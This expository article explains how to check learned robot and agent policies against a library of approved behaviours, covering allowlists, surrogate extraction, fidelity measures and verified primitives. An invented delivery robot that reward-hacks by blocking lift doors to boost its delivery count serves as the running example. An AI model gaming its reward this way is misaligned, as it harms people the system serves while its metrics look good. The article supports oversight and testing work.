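# Checking What a Machine-Learning Policy Has Learned Against a Library of Approved Behaviours

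## What it means to check a learned policy against approved behaviours

Checking a learned policy against a library of approved behaviours is a way to test, and sometimes control, a system whose decisions come from machine learning. People decide in advance what the system may do and under which conditions. A checker then compares what the system does with the library and treats anything it cannot match as unapproved, including behaviour nobody thought to forbid. Versions of this check appear in military test and evaluation, robotics, safe reinforcement learning, intrusion detection and, more recently, the security of software agents built on language models.

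The field has no single name for this approach, but its components are much the same whatever it is called. *A Framework for Evidence-Based Licensure of Adaptive Autonomous Systems* (Tate, Grier and colleagues, 2016) uses the broader term "oracle-based testing". *Discovering Decision Manifolds to Assure Trusted Autonomous Systems* (Litton, Drusinsky and Michael, 2024) lists correctness properties, formal specifications, natural-language requirements and assertions as closely related terms, and adds another. Security engineers use the term "allowlists".

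### Policies, traces and training

A policy is the rule by which a system chooses an action from what it observes. A thermostat's policy can be stated in one sentence, but a learned policy is usually a neural network, a mathematical function with many numbers that training adjusts. The standard notation is π(a | s), the probability that the policy π takes action a in state s. Because this is a probability, the same policy can act differently on two visits to the same state.

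A trace is the recorded sequence of observations, actions and effects from one run of the policy. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) writes it as s₀a₀r₁, s₁a₁r₂ and so on, listing a state, the action the system took there and a numerical reward, then the next state. On a real machine, the log holds sensor readings instead of true states, and a checker can compare only what someone chose to log.

In reinforcement learning, a system tries different actions, and training shifts its policy towards whatever brings in the most reward over time. *Rule-Guided Reinforcement Learning Policy Evaluation and Improvement* (2025) gives the usual target as the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. The designer chooses the reward, and training produces a policy that earns it, sometimes by a method the designer never intended.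 This is known as reward hacking. *Formal Methods in Robot Policy Learning and Verification* (Manganaris, Giammarino and colleagues, 2025) lists it among the reasons reward functions have so far failed to make robot policies trustworthy.

Imitation learning trains a policy to perform a task as an expert, often a person steering the robot, has demonstrated it. The simplest version is behaviour cloning, which *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) treats as ordinary supervised learning. Training adjusts the policy to make the expert's recorded action in each situation more probable. For a policy that outputs probabilities, this means minimising the sum of −log π(a | s) over the recorded pairs of situation s and expert action a.

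A policy trained entirely on approved demonstrations still needs to be checked. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) explains that a low error on the demonstrations does not guarantee success once the policy runs on its own, because success then depends on whether the demonstrations covered the states the policy reaches. A small mistake can put the robot in a state the expert never visited, where the next mistake may well be larger.

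### An invented example

The following example is invented, and later sections reuse it. A delivery robot carries parcels between the floors of an office building. Its owners have approved five behaviours.

| Approved behaviour | What the robot does | Conditions of approval |
|---|---|---|
| Follow corridor | Drives along a corridor, keeping to one side | In corridors, at walking pace or slower |
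| Stop for a person | Halts, and moves on once the way is clear | Anywhere, while someone is in its path |
| Ride the lift | Enters, stands inside, leaves at its floor | When the lift has room |
| Dock | Connects to the charger | At the charging station |
| Wait | Stands still until the next job | In marked bays, clear of doors |

The engineers trained the robot by reinforcement learning, with a reward for every parcel delivered and a small deduction for every minute spent. The lift is slow and many people use it. During training, the policy learned to park the robot in the lift doorway. The door sensor detects an obstacle and the doors stay open, so the lift cannot leave before the robot's next parcel is ready. The delivery figures improve, but everyone else has to take the stairs.

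From here on, a *behaviour* is a recognisable pattern in traces, described at a stated level of detail, together with the conditions in which it occurs. (Manganaris and colleagues use the word more strictly, for the whole sequence of states that a system passes through.) The *library* is the set of behaviours that people have approved in advance, and each of these is an *entry*. A *description map* turns a raw trace into a form that the checker can compare with the library. A step like this is necessary because no two trips down a corridor produce identical numbers. The checker then uses a *matching rule* to decide whether the described behaviour counts as an entry.

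Let d be the description map, and let each library entry be a pair (b, c), where b is a behaviour and c its conditions. A stretch of trace τ passes if, for at least one entry, d(τ) counts as an instance of b under the matching rule and the conditions c held at the time.

The doorway example shows how much the checker's result depends on d. If the description contains only wheel speed, a robot parked in the doorway looks the same as one waiting in its bay, and the checker accepts it. This is a *missed deviation*, an unacceptable behaviour that passes as a match. If the description also includes the robot's position and the state of the lift doors, no entry fits, and the behaviour is *out-of-library*. But a finer description can also lead to a *false alarm*, where a strict checker flags acceptable behaviour, such as the robot halting on the threshold for two seconds because somebody is stepping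 out.

### Allowlists and refusal by default

A library used in this way is an allowlist, or a whitelist in older texts. It lists what the system may do, and the check refuses or flags anything else. A blocklist lists what the system must not do and allows everything else. If the robot's owners had written a blocklist with entries for hitting people, entering stairwells and speeding, it would have let the robot park in the lift doorway, because none of those entries covers that.

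The case for refusing by default comes from computer security. In *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975), Saltzer and Schroeder call this the principle of fail-safe defaults: "Base access decisions on permission rather than exclusion." They credit the idea to E. Glaser, who suggested it in 1965. They argue that the designers of a large system will have thought too little about some of its objects, and that it is safer to deny access to those by default. Their better argument is that an error in a permission-based scheme tends to block legitimate access, which people notice quickly, whereas an error in an exclusion-based scheme tends to allow access that should be blocked, which may never be noticed in normal use.

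This carries over fairly well to behaviour. If the library omits reversing out of a dead end, the robot will get stuck in its first week and someone will complain. But if a blocklist omits lift doorways, the robot's performance figures go up, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

The analogy weakens in two places. First, Saltzer and Schroeder could call a refusal safe because, in their setting, a program that fails to open a file has done no harm. But if a checker freezes a robot halfway through the lift doors, the refusal causes the harm it was supposed to prevent. Refusal in operation therefore needs a *fallback*, a simple and trusted action or controller that takes over when the check fails, such as backing out to the nearest bay. Second, behaviour is harder to recognise than a file request, which identifies the file. Behaviour has no label, so it has to be identified by a matching rule.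 If that rule is too loose, an allowlist can permit things that no one approved, just as a blocklist can.

Software agents avoid some of the recognition problem because their actions often come with names. *SOCpilot* (2026) describes a system in which language models help security teams respond to incidents. The designers declare a catalogue of actions, and the system removes and logs any proposed action that is not in it before applying further rules. The filter does not remove actions that are in the catalogue but wrong for the incident, so an entry needs conditions as well as a name.

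### The answer key, the grader and the score

In software testing, an oracle is whatever tells the tester if the result of a test is right. Tate and colleagues, writing at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA) for the US Air Force Research Laboratory, extend the idea to whole autonomous systems. Their "normative oracle" is a mechanism for assessing how desirable an observed behaviour is, and it has three parts:

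1. a standard that specifies desirable and undesirable behaviour ("the answer key");
2. a method of comparing observed behaviour with the standard ("the grader");
3. a way of characterising the result, possibly as a number ("the score").

In a library check, the library is the answer key, and the description map and matching rule together are the grader. The score may be pass or fail, or a degree of compliance. The later sections cover, in order, how to describe behaviour, build the library, match behaviour against it, judge how far to trust a result, and respond to that result.

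Tate and colleagues insist that the standard be independent of the system under test, and they derive theirs from what users require. Independence matters especially for a learned policy. The reward is already a kind of standard, but training optimises the policy to score well on it, so a high reward, like the doorway robot's, is weak evidence that the policy behaves as people wish.

Unlike a library, an oracle can also judge an action by its results, without knowing beforehand what the right action would have been. Tate and colleagues observe that choosing a good path through rough terrain may be difficult, but it is easy to see that getting stuck is bad. They want this kind of judgement to leave room for invention, because they think part of gaining confidence that a system has really learned is seeing it respond well to situations that nobody foresaw. A strict library check would flag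 many of those responses, good and bad, because no entry covers them. However, somebody still has to decide which results to measure. The robot passes if it is scored on parcels, and its failure is detected only if someone thought to measure how long other people wait for the lift.

### Three times to check

The check can run on a finished policy before deployment, during training, or during operation, and these make rather different demands.

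Before deployment, testers run a fixed policy in a simulator or on a test site, collect traces and compare them with the library. Nothing in operation depends on the result yet, so the comparison can be slow, use whole traces and involve human judges. However, it covers only the runs that took place. Litton and colleagues point out that relatively mature systems, including many self-driving cars, fail critically so rarely that testing alone is unlikely to reveal the failures.

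A check during training can change what the policy learns by blocking an unapproved action, or reducing its reward, before the policy learns to repeat it. It also encounters far more unlisted behaviour than a check after training, because reinforcement learning depends on trying things out. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, describe a widely used scheme called ε-greedy, in which the system picks a random action with probability ε and otherwise takes the action it currently rates best. Some of the flagged actions will therefore result from random exploration and be weak evidence of how the finished policy will act.

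In operation, the checker has to judge an unfinished trace quickly, on whatever hardware the machine carries. Tate and colleagues doubt that every oracle can be used this way. Automating the criteria in real time may be impossible or may need more size, weight or power than the system can spare, and some judgements will always rest with human experts. They also warn that once a check becomes part of the system, the system needs a new check from outside, and they give the Boeing 787 as an example. Its developers took a test for misaligned data packets in the aircraft's transponder and built it into the software that handled those packets. They set no new standard for the handler and did not monitor it during testing, so they did not know how often packets were misaligned or how long recovery took.

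A check at the first of these times does not always remove the need for one at the last. Complete mediation, another of Saltzer and Schroeder's principles, requires a check on every access to every object, and scepticism about any scheme that saves effort by remembering an earlier answer. A pass before deployment is a remembered answer. It may stay valid for a long time if the policy is fixed and the building does not change, but a policy that keeps learning in the field can come to act differently on the same inputs, and the old pass then no longer applies to it.

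### Why a hand-written state machine is easier

Much of this effort would be unnecessary if the robot ran on a hand-written state machine, a program that is always in one of a few named states and moves between them when specified events occur. *Formalisms for Robotic Mission Specification and Execution* (2026) calls state machines a common choice for controlling robots at the level of tasks. Gammelli and colleagues give the example of a parking gate with four states (down, raising, up, lowering), five events and three commands. The programmer writes out each rule, for instance that a car's arrival while the gate is down starts the gate rising, and a reviewer can read the behaviours from the code. The reviewer can also find missing rules without running the program, because four states and five events make only twenty cases to check. For example, the eight representative rules in the book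 include none for a car that arrives while the gate is lowering. Large state machines are harder to review, because the number of states can grow combinatorially with the number of things that influence a decision, but every behaviour is still written in the code. A neural network's behaviour comes from all of its numbers acting together, so no line tells the robot to park in the doorway, and no part traces neatly back to a requirement. Reviewers mostly have to run the policy, watch what it does, and describe it in words or measurements.

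## Describing a policy's behaviour in a form that can be compared

A library check compares descriptions of runs. The description map d: T → D assigns each possible trace in T a description in D. An entry's conditions must also come from the log, so it is simplest to include them in the description. If d(τ₁) = d(τ₂), the checker must give both traces the same verdict, so whoever designs d also decides which differences between runs can affect the result.

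### Coarse maps and fine maps

Suppose the delivery robot logs its position to the nearest centimetre ten times a second, along with its speed, the state of the lift doors and whether anyone is in its path. If the map keeps only whether the robot is moving, D has two members, moving and stopped. As with wheel speed alone, stopping in the lift doorway then gets the same description as stopping in a marked bay. A stricter matching rule cannot separate the two, because the map has already discarded the information that distinguishes them.

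At the other extreme, the map keeps the whole log, so a thirty-second drive along a corridor is described by 300 positions. Even if each position could take only two values, a centimetre apart, that one drive would have 2³⁰⁰ possible descriptions, or roughly 10⁹⁰. With a thousand good drives in the library, a new good drive would almost certainly match none of them, so a checker that required an exact match would flag nearly every run.

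A workable map lies between the two. Say the owners divide the building into five zones (corridor, bay, charger, lift threshold and lift interior). For each moment, they record the zone, whether the robot is moving, whether the lift doors are open and whether a person is in its path. That gives 5 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 40 possible descriptions, few enough to review by hand. Parking in an empty doorway becomes "threshold, still, doors open, nobody in path", which fits no entry. But when a passenger walks up and waits for the robot to move, the description changes to "threshold, still, doors open, person in path", which fits the entry "Stop for a person". Recording how long the robot has stood there would help, but five bands of duration would increase the number of descriptions someone has to judge from 40 to 200.

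False alarms from a fine map are easier to fix than missed deviations from a coarse one, because a looser matching rule can ignore extra detail, but no later step can recover detail left out of the description. Keeping the raw traces therefore makes sense even if the checker works from a coarse description, so that reviewers can apply a finer map to old runs.

### Levels of description

Five levels of description are in use. The table shows how each might record the doorway incident.

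| Level | Possible record of the incident | What the record loses | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| State-action pairs | "On threshold, doors open: stay still", 2,400 times | Order and duration | Grouping similar states |
| Symbolic events | Delivered parcel, reached threshold, stopped, received next job | Anything without a symbol | Choosing symbols and detecting them reliably |
| Named skills | "Wait" | How the robot carried out the skill | Building a recogniser for skills |
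| Effects on objects | Lift doors open for four minutes | How the robot caused the effect | Sensing objects and attributing changes to the robot |
| Extracted rules or automata | "If no parcel is ready, stand on the threshold" | Decisions where the rules and the policy differ | Extracting the rules and testing them against the policy |

State-action pairs are easy to collect and count, but they contain little information about timing. In a simulated control task described in *Auditability Is Not One Property* (Liu, 2026), a single rule was based on as many as 12,953 recorded steps but held no information about when its action should stop.

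Sequences of symbolic events record the order in which things happen. Manganaris and colleagues describe the usual formal device, a labelling function that maps each state to the set of simple statements true in it. Their example is a robot in a building with a storage room, two offices, a conference room and a break room. It needs six statements, one for the robot's presence in each room and one for whether the conference room is busy. A formula in linear temporal logic, a language for statements about order in time, can then require the robot to keep returning to both offices, stay out of the conference room while it is busy, and eventually visit the break room. The record omits the robot's speed and whether it scraped a door frame. Signal temporal logic keeps some measurements by comparing a measured quantity with a threshold over a stated interval, so it can express a rule such as "never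 block the lift doors for more than ten seconds". For software agents, the events may form a provenance graph that links each action to the data it was based on.

The delivery robot's five entries are named skills. A common formal version of a skill, which Liu calls an option, has three parts: the states in which the skill may start, a policy to follow while it runs, and a condition for stopping. A checker that records only the skill's name loses all three. It may also record the wrong name. The recogniser needs a "none of these" option, because if it has to choose among the five approved names, it might well label the doorway incident "Wait".

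Describing the robot's behaviour by its effects on objects would expose the incident more directly, because the lift doors have their own sensor and the passengers care about the doors. Some designs use an allowlist of permitted changes to objects. However, an acceptable result can hide an unacceptable method, as when a parcel arrives on time after the robot has forced its way through a crowd.

### Extracting a readable surrogate

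The first four levels record what a policy did on particular runs. Extraction is meant to show what it would do more generally, by training a simpler model, called a surrogate, to imitate it. An influential method is VIPER, which Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, designed to turn a neural network into a decision tree. A decision tree is a branching series of yes/no tests on the inputs, with an action at the end of each branch. The procedure runs as follows:

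1. Run the network and record the states it visits, each with the action it chooses there.
2. Resample these records so that the states where a bad action costs most appear most often.
3. Train a decision tree on the resampled records.
4. Run the tree. Its mistakes take it to new states, so look up the network's action in each of these and add the results to the records.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end keep the tree that does best in validation.

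Step 4 comes from an earlier imitation-learning method called DAgger and counters the drift into unfamiliar states that also affects behaviour cloning. Step 2, which weights the states, was new. The weight of a state s is V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a), where V(s) is the total reward the network can expect from s onwards, and Q(s, a) is the total if it first takes action a. The weight is therefore the expected reward lost by taking the worst possible action in s. In the video game Pong, VIPER produced a tree of 769 nodes that scored the maximum of 21 points, whereas DAgger without the weighting needed 7,967 nodes to reach the same score.

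Trees are much easier to verify than networks. Bastani and colleagues used an automated solver on a 31-node tree for a toy version of Pong, and it found a case in which the paddle oscillates and may miss a ball that starts near the edge. They corrected the tree and proved, in under five seconds, that the new version never loses. However, *Interpretable and Editable Programmatic Tree Policies for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that although one can always compute the rules behind a VIPER tree's action, people cannot work through a deep tree themselves. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) extracts a description of behaviour from a tree of this kind and has a language model put it into words. The result may be easier to read, but this adds another step at which the description can depart from the policy.

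A tree that tests only the current observation cannot represent a policy with memory, which may respond differently to the same observation at different times. For recurrent networks, which carry a memory vector from one step to the next, Koul, Fern and Greydanus (2018), in *Learning Finite State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks*, extract a finite-state machine instead. They run the network and record its memory vectors and its internal summaries of each observation. They then train two small networks to compress these records into units that can take only the values −1, 0 and 1, and to rebuild the originals from the compressed form. They insert both networks into the policy, which limits its memory to a finite number of values. If performance drops, they retrain the altered policy to reproduce the original's action probabilities. Finally, they run it again, record the transitions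 in a table, and merge interchangeable states and observations. *Re-understanding Finite-State Representations of Recurrent Policy Networks* (2020) notes that it makes no difference how the original policy was learned.

For Pong, one such machine shrank from 373 states and 372 observation symbols to 3 and 10, with no loss of score. The results for two other games are more useful to a reviewer. In Freeway, a game about crossing a busy road, the machine had one state and one observation symbol, because the policy pressed "up" at every step and ignored the screen. In Bowling, the policy played a fixed sequence of actions and then repeated a loop, which Koul and colleagues say was not obvious from watching it play. A check of traces could easily pass a policy that ignores the screen, as long as the traffic in the tests allowed it to cross. The symbols in these machines have no names, so someone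 still has to work out what each one means.

### Fidelity, and what approving a surrogate leaves out

Fidelity is the share of decisions on which the surrogate and the policy agree. For a surrogate g, a policy π and N test states, it is F = (1/N) Σ 1[g(sᵢ) = π(sᵢ)], where the bracket is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Its value depends on which states are tested. *ReShap* (2026) uses this measure to compare three kinds of surrogate for game-playing policies. It leaves out one result in each of two games because the recorded runs contained fewer than two distinct actions. On runs like those, a surrogate that always chose the one recorded action would score 100%.

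A high fidelity score can also hide a serious disagreement. Bastani and colleagues construct a case in which an agent moves along a line of states for a reward of up to T, where T is the number of steps allowed. The best policy goes left and turns off at a side exit to collect T. A surrogate that always goes left disagrees with it in only one state, but misses the exit and earns nothing. One that always goes right disagrees almost everywhere, but earns only slightly less than T. With T = 30, their fidelities are about 97% and 3% respectively. Milder cases occur with real surrogates. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling* (2025), one surrogate for the game MsPacman matched its policy on 82.9% of decisions but played badly, while one for RoadRunner matched on 54.7% and outscored the policy it imitated.

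When actions are continuous, such as a steering angle, exact agreement is rare, so researchers measure the size of the error. *ORCAID* (2026) uses the mean squared difference between the surrogate's action and the policy's. A surrogate with a small average error can still behave differently from the policy. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that, given the same recorded states, a tree applied forces close to those of a network trained to balance a pole on a cart. Over a whole run, however, the tree switched rapidly between extreme forces, while the network pushed smoothly. *DreamTest* (2026) therefore checks separately whether a surrogate reproduces the agent's actions, the course of the run and the time at which it ends.

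Reviewing a surrogate does not check the decisions on which the policy differs from it. If the delivery robot makes one decision a second for eight hours, a surrogate with 99% fidelity differs from it on 288 decisions, or nearly five minutes of the day. That is long enough to include the whole doorway incident. The surrogate might pass review because it never stops in a doorway, while the robot continues to hold up the lift.

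An extracted model can also have faults that the original policy lacks. The fault that the solver found in the toy Pong tree was absent from the original network, though Bastani and colleagues add that they had no way of knowing whether the network had other faults. In Breakout, Koul and colleagues found that their machine did not press the fire button after clearing the first board, whereas the original policy did. Compression had lost this rare but essential step, so the machine scored at most 423, compared with the original's 773.

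Proving that the surrogate and policy agree on every input would show that the surrogate is fully faithful, but this is difficult even for fairly simple models. *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) cites a proof that deciding whether one decision tree is equivalent to a given collection of trees is NP-hard, which means that no known method stays fast in the worst case as the models grow. The owners have two practical options. They can deploy the surrogate in place of the network, so that they run the model they approved. This may reduce performance. A VIPER-style tree for a simulated running robot scored 4,014 against the network's 4,189, and at 9,757 nodes it was hardly readable. Or they can use the surrogate to choose which situations to test the real policy in. *DreamTest* does this with a learned simulator, which ranks the situations likely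 to cause failure before the actual agent faces them.

### A test of rules against actions

Two policies can yield similar rules but behave differently. Liu, of the company PARRAWA AI, reported a clear example in a preprint of September 2026. The study splits auditability into six properties and tests each separately: trace integrity, lossless compression, rule coverage, agreement in behaviour, the quality of a policy assembled from the rules, and the reliability of estimates of future reward.

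The experiments used two standard simulated tasks. In CartPole, the policy pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 500 steps, scoring one point per step. In Acrobot, it must swing up a two-link pendulum, and it scores −500 if it runs out of time. Liu trained eight policies for each task from different random seeds (the starting values for the random numbers in training).

Liu's description map sorts each measurement into one of four bins. The bin boundaries come from runs of a random policy and stay the same for all eight seeds. CartPole has four measurements, so there are 4⁴ = 256 possible descriptions, or "symbols". Acrobot has two more measurements, which raises the number to 4⁶ = 4,096. The rules covered 193 symbols (75%) in CartPole but only 608 (15%) in Acrobot.

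A passive observer builds the rule bank by counting how often the policy takes each action in each symbol during training. It admits the rule "in symbol c, take action a" if the policy took action a at least 8 times in that symbol and on at least 70% of visits. For example, if a policy visits a symbol 20 times and pushes left on 15 of those visits, "push left" becomes a rule for that symbol, but if it pushes left 13 times and right 7 times, the symbol gets no rule.

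Liu then merged the eight banks into a single policy. In a *blind spot*, a state for which no bank has a rule, the merged policy uses the averaged preferences of the eight networks. Only 1.7% of its decisions in CartPole were in blind spots, but it averaged 206 steps on a test where four of the eight original policies reached 500, so high coverage did not guarantee good behaviour. In an earlier pilot with a 90% threshold, the banks held so few rules that every decision was in a blind spot.

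The Acrobot results also depended on which actions the observer counted. During training, the policies picked actions at random according to their probabilities, but in deployment they always took the most probable one. Rebuilding the rules from the most probable actions improved the merged policy's average score from −443 to −142.

The study had three training arms. The baseline arm trained normally. The audit-only arm added the observer and produced networks byte-for-byte identical to the baseline's, so the observer did not affect training. In the constrained arm, whenever a rule from the policy's own earlier trace applied during training, the system forced the rule's action.

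In CartPole, the constraint lowered the average score from 327 to 272. Three seeds improved and five got worse, including all four that had reached 500 without it. When the rules were switched off after training, the constrained networks averaged only 225. The constraint raised the share of test steps covered by the rules from 48% to 76%, but on the covered states, the network's own choice matched the rule 68% of the time, down from 89%. Every Acrobot policy scored −500 with or without the constraint, so that comparison is uninformative.

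Liu identifies two mechanisms behind this. The network learned nothing from forced actions under the training method used, and between 37% and 74% of training steps were forced. The observer also kept counting forced actions as evidence for the rules that had forced them. Forced actions supplied 68% of the observations behind the final banks, and the observer never withdrew a rule in any seed. The same loop could occur with a library learned from a policy's own traces if its owners enforce it during training and then treat the rising match rate as a sign of success.

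To compare two banks, Liu divides the number of rules they share by the number of distinct rules in both (the Jaccard similarity). The average over all pairs of CartPole policies was 0.56. For seeds 11 and 29 it was 0.58, and the two banks gave the same action for all 77 symbols that both covered. Yet on 10,000 fresh states, half from each policy's own runs, these two policies chose the same action only 51.4% of the time, when chance agreement with two actions is about 50%. In testing, seed 11 kept the pole up for all 500 steps, while seed 29 averaged 131.

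One reason may be that the bins are too coarse, so that two policies share a rule for a symbol but differ on many of the states inside it. Liu leaves this possibility open, and also shows that the policies acted very differently on the states each other visited. On the states that seed 29 visited, seed 11 chose one action 4,994 times out of 5,000, while seed 29 divided its choices almost evenly. Another likely reason is that the rules summarise the whole of training, whereas the agreement test used the finished policies. The agreement figure comes from one pair of policies on one simple task, so it cannot show how often policies with similar rules act differently, but it does show that comparing rules is no substitute for comparing actions. A check against a library written in these symbols could have approved both policies because they share 77 rules, even though one of them soon drops the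 pole.

### When policies act alike but yield different rules

Policies can also behave identically while relying on different inputs. Gross, Betten and Spieker (2025), in *Translating the Rashomon Effect to Sequential Decision-Making Tasks*, trained several networks on the same expert decisions, changing only the random seed. They then used a model checker, a program that explores every state a policy can reach in a formal model of its environment, to pick out networks that took the same action in every state they reached. Some of these networks relied on different inputs. For example, one might give most weight to its fuel level and another to its position.

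The extraction method can introduce differences that don't come from the policy. Koul and colleagues extracted four machines from a single Pong network, each at a different compression setting. Three had 3 states and one had 4, and the number of observation symbols ranged from 10 to 12. All four scored the maximum of 21.

A library of approved rules could reject a policy that behaves exactly as an approved one does. Suppose two versions of a delivery robot stop at the same point in every test. The rule extracted from one is "stop if anything is within a metre", and the rule from the other is "stop if the camera detects a person". If the library contains only the distance rule, the camera version fails, which is a false alarm judging by the tests alone. But the difference may matter outside the tests, for instance when a large box hides an approaching person from the camera. It is better to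 approve what a policy does under stated conditions, and to use differences between rules to choose further tests.

Gross and colleagues provide some support for this. They found that combined networks with identical verified behaviour were more robust to changes in the environment than the individual networks. If the networks had also acted identically after those changes, combining them would have made no difference.

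## Writing a library from requirements and verified controllers

Writing a library from the top down means starting from what users need, as Tate and colleagues do, before looking at what the policy does. This prevents people from approving a behaviour, such as parking in a lift doorway, merely because the robot already does it. But it is difficult for people to write down what they want in enough detail for a machine to check.

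### From user requirements to testable standards

Tate and colleagues start with a broad claim about the system and break it into narrower claims that support it. For example, the claim that a drone will not crash into obstacles depends partly on a narrower claim that it can detect man-made structures in flight. Each claim needs evidence and an argument for why the evidence supports it. They call the claims, evidence and arguments together a dependability case.

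Suppose the people in the delivery robot's building ask that the robot not inconvenience anyone using the lift. That request is too vague to test, so the owners might break it down into leaving room for passengers, letting people out first and keeping the doorway clear. The last of these becomes testable once they choose a measurement and a limit, for example that the robot never stands in the lift doorway for more than ten seconds at a time, according to its position log. Since the owners chose the ten-second limit, they should ask the passengers whether it is short enough.

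A robot that never used the lift would meet all three standards but deliver nothing to other floors. Tate and colleagues cite a result from theoretical computer science that any claim of this kind can be split into safety claims, about what will not happen, and liveness claims, about what must eventually happen. The library therefore also needs a claim that parcels reach other floors. The owners would set a deadline for this, because nobody can tell from a trace that ends before delivery whether the parcel would eventually have arrived.

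A standard can score an outcome without specifying the ideal action. For example, the owners don't have to decide whether the robot, when a lift is crowded, should wait for the next one or take another job first. But the score comes only after the robot has acted, so the owners also need limits on the actions themselves to prevent harm that nobody can undo, such as knocking a person over.

### The conditions on a drone's licence

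Tate and colleagues compare approval to a driving licence, which covers certain vehicles on public roads for certain purposes. Their main example is a drone that plans its own reconnaissance flights around a given target. High wind pushes it off its intended path and makes its estimates of its own speed less accurate, which leads to collision problems near trees, buildings and utility poles. They suggest licensing it in this order:

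1. light wind over flat terrain;
2. either heavier wind or obstructed terrain, with a separate certification for each, but not both at once;
3. general operations.

If an entry is a pair (b, c) of a behaviour and its conditions, then b is self-directed reconnaissance at every stage, and only c grows.

The second stage also shows why a library should list combinations of conditions. Suppose the owners of such a drone stored its second licence as two lines, "wind: light or heavy" and "terrain: flat or obstructed". A program that checked each line separately would accept a flight in heavy wind among trees, which is the one combination the licence leaves out. Evidence that the drone can handle each condition alone does not show that it can handle both together, because heavy wind uses up the margin for error that the drone needs near obstacles.

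### What an entry contains

A usable entry has five parts: the conditions in which the behaviour may start, the actions or outcomes it permits, the condition that ends it, the limits that apply while it runs, and the evidence for approving it. In the first section's library, "Ride the lift" had only one condition, that the lift has room. A complete entry might look like this, with invented figures.

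| Part | Entry for "Ride the lift" |
|---|---|
| Starting conditions | The robot has a job on another floor. The lift is at the robot's floor with its doors open and at least one square metre of clear space inside. Nobody is getting in or out, and no fire alarm is sounding. |
| Permitted actions | Drive in at up to 0.5 metres per second, stand still in the clear space, and drive out at the requested floor. Pause for a person in the way, or back out and give up the attempt. |
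| End condition | The robot is at least one metre clear of the doors, either on the requested floor or, after giving up, on the floor where it started. |
| Limits | No contact with people. No more than ten seconds on the threshold per crossing. No more than four minutes from start to end. |
| Evidence | 300 rides in this building with the current version of the policy, from randomly chosen permitted starting conditions, with no breach of the entry. |

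The doorway incident violates this entry's ten-second limit. The entry allows a two-second halt for somebody stepping out, so it also avoids the false alarm described earlier. The description map has to record everything the entry mentions, which now includes the clear space in the lift and the time spent on the threshold.

One loophole from the previous section remains. Once a passenger comes up to wait, the robot parked on the threshold still matches "Stop for a person", which has no ten-second limit. A limit in one entry does not restrict the others, so the owners must either add the ten-second limit to every entry that could apply on the threshold or write a prohibition that overrides them all.

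Approval also needs a way to lapse when conditions change. Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, describe a software assistant that prepares a report and queues it for delivery. Before the message goes out, the recipient's contact details may change or somebody may withdraw approval. The lift entry has the same problem if the fire alarm sounds during the ride, so the owners should decide which starting conditions must hold throughout.

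### Combining verified primitives

For some entries the evidence can be a formal guarantee. Benton, Solowjow and Akella (2023), in *Verifiable Learned Behaviors via Motion Primitive Composition*, build large behaviours from motion primitives, which are small reusable movements. Each primitive has four parts, much like those of an entry:

- a set of parameters, such as the possible destinations;
- an acceptance function, which gives the parameters that are valid in the current situation;
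- a controller that carries out the movement;
- a function that gives the set of states in which the movement should end.

For a robot moving between neighbouring cells of a grid, the parameter is the destination cell and the acceptance function lists the adjacent cells. The controller drives the robot to the destination cell, and the movement should end somewhere inside it.

A behaviour is then a directed graph whose nodes are primitives and whose edges determine which primitive runs next and with what parameters. In the simulated demonstration, a language model writes the graph from a request in plain English, but it can use only the primitives supplied. The delivery robot's trip to another floor would be a short graph in which the robot drives to the lift, rides it, and drives to the right office.

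To verify a behaviour, Benton and colleagues run it from starting situations chosen at random from those permitted. A run succeeds if the behaviour finishes and every primitive ends in the set of states specified for it. If the true success rate were below 1 − ε, the chance that all N runs succeed would be less than (1 − ε)ᴺ. So when all N runs succeed, Benton and colleagues can claim a success rate of at least 1 − ε with confidence 1 − (1 − ε)ᴺ.

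The simulated agent searched a 10 × 10 grid containing 30 obstacles and three goals, then travelled back and forth five times between a goal and its starting point. It succeeded in all 100 runs. Since 0.95¹⁰⁰ is about 0.006, this supports a success rate of at least 95% with 99.4% confidence. A further 2,000 runs also succeeded. A real robot arm scooped granular material from one container into another and succeeded in all 59 runs, just enough to support a success rate of at least 95% with 95% confidence.

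"Verified" here means a statistical guarantee from sampled runs. The guarantee depends on the tests being independent samples of the situations that matter, and on the system staying the same. In the scooping tests, a computer chose random positions for the containers, so the figure applies to containers placed that way. The checks also cover only where each primitive ends, so a robot that scraped along a wall but still reached its destination could pass. A graph that sent the robot to the wrong office could also pass, because no check compares the graph with the original request.

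The same formula applies to the lift entry. With 300 rides and no breaches, 0.99³⁰⁰ is about 0.049, so the owners can claim a success rate of at least 99% with 95% confidence. If the robot takes 40 rides a day, a 99% success rate would still allow a breach every two or three days, so the owners may well want stronger evidence.

### Funnel libraries

In *Funnel Libraries for Real-Time Robust Feedback Motion Planning*, Majumdar and Tedrake (2017) compute a funnel for each manoeuvre in advance, which gives a guarantee that does not rely on sampling. A funnel is a region around the planned path that the robot cannot leave while it runs the matching controller, as long as disturbances stay within a stated bound.

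Let V(x, t) measure how far the state x is from the plan at time t. The funnel at time t is the set of states with V(x, t) ≤ ρ(t), where ρ(t) sets the funnel's width. To prove that the robot stays inside, it is enough to show that wherever V = ρ, V grows more slowly than ρ under every permitted disturbance. The robot could leave only by crossing the edge, and this condition ensures that at the edge it always moves inwards relative to the funnel.

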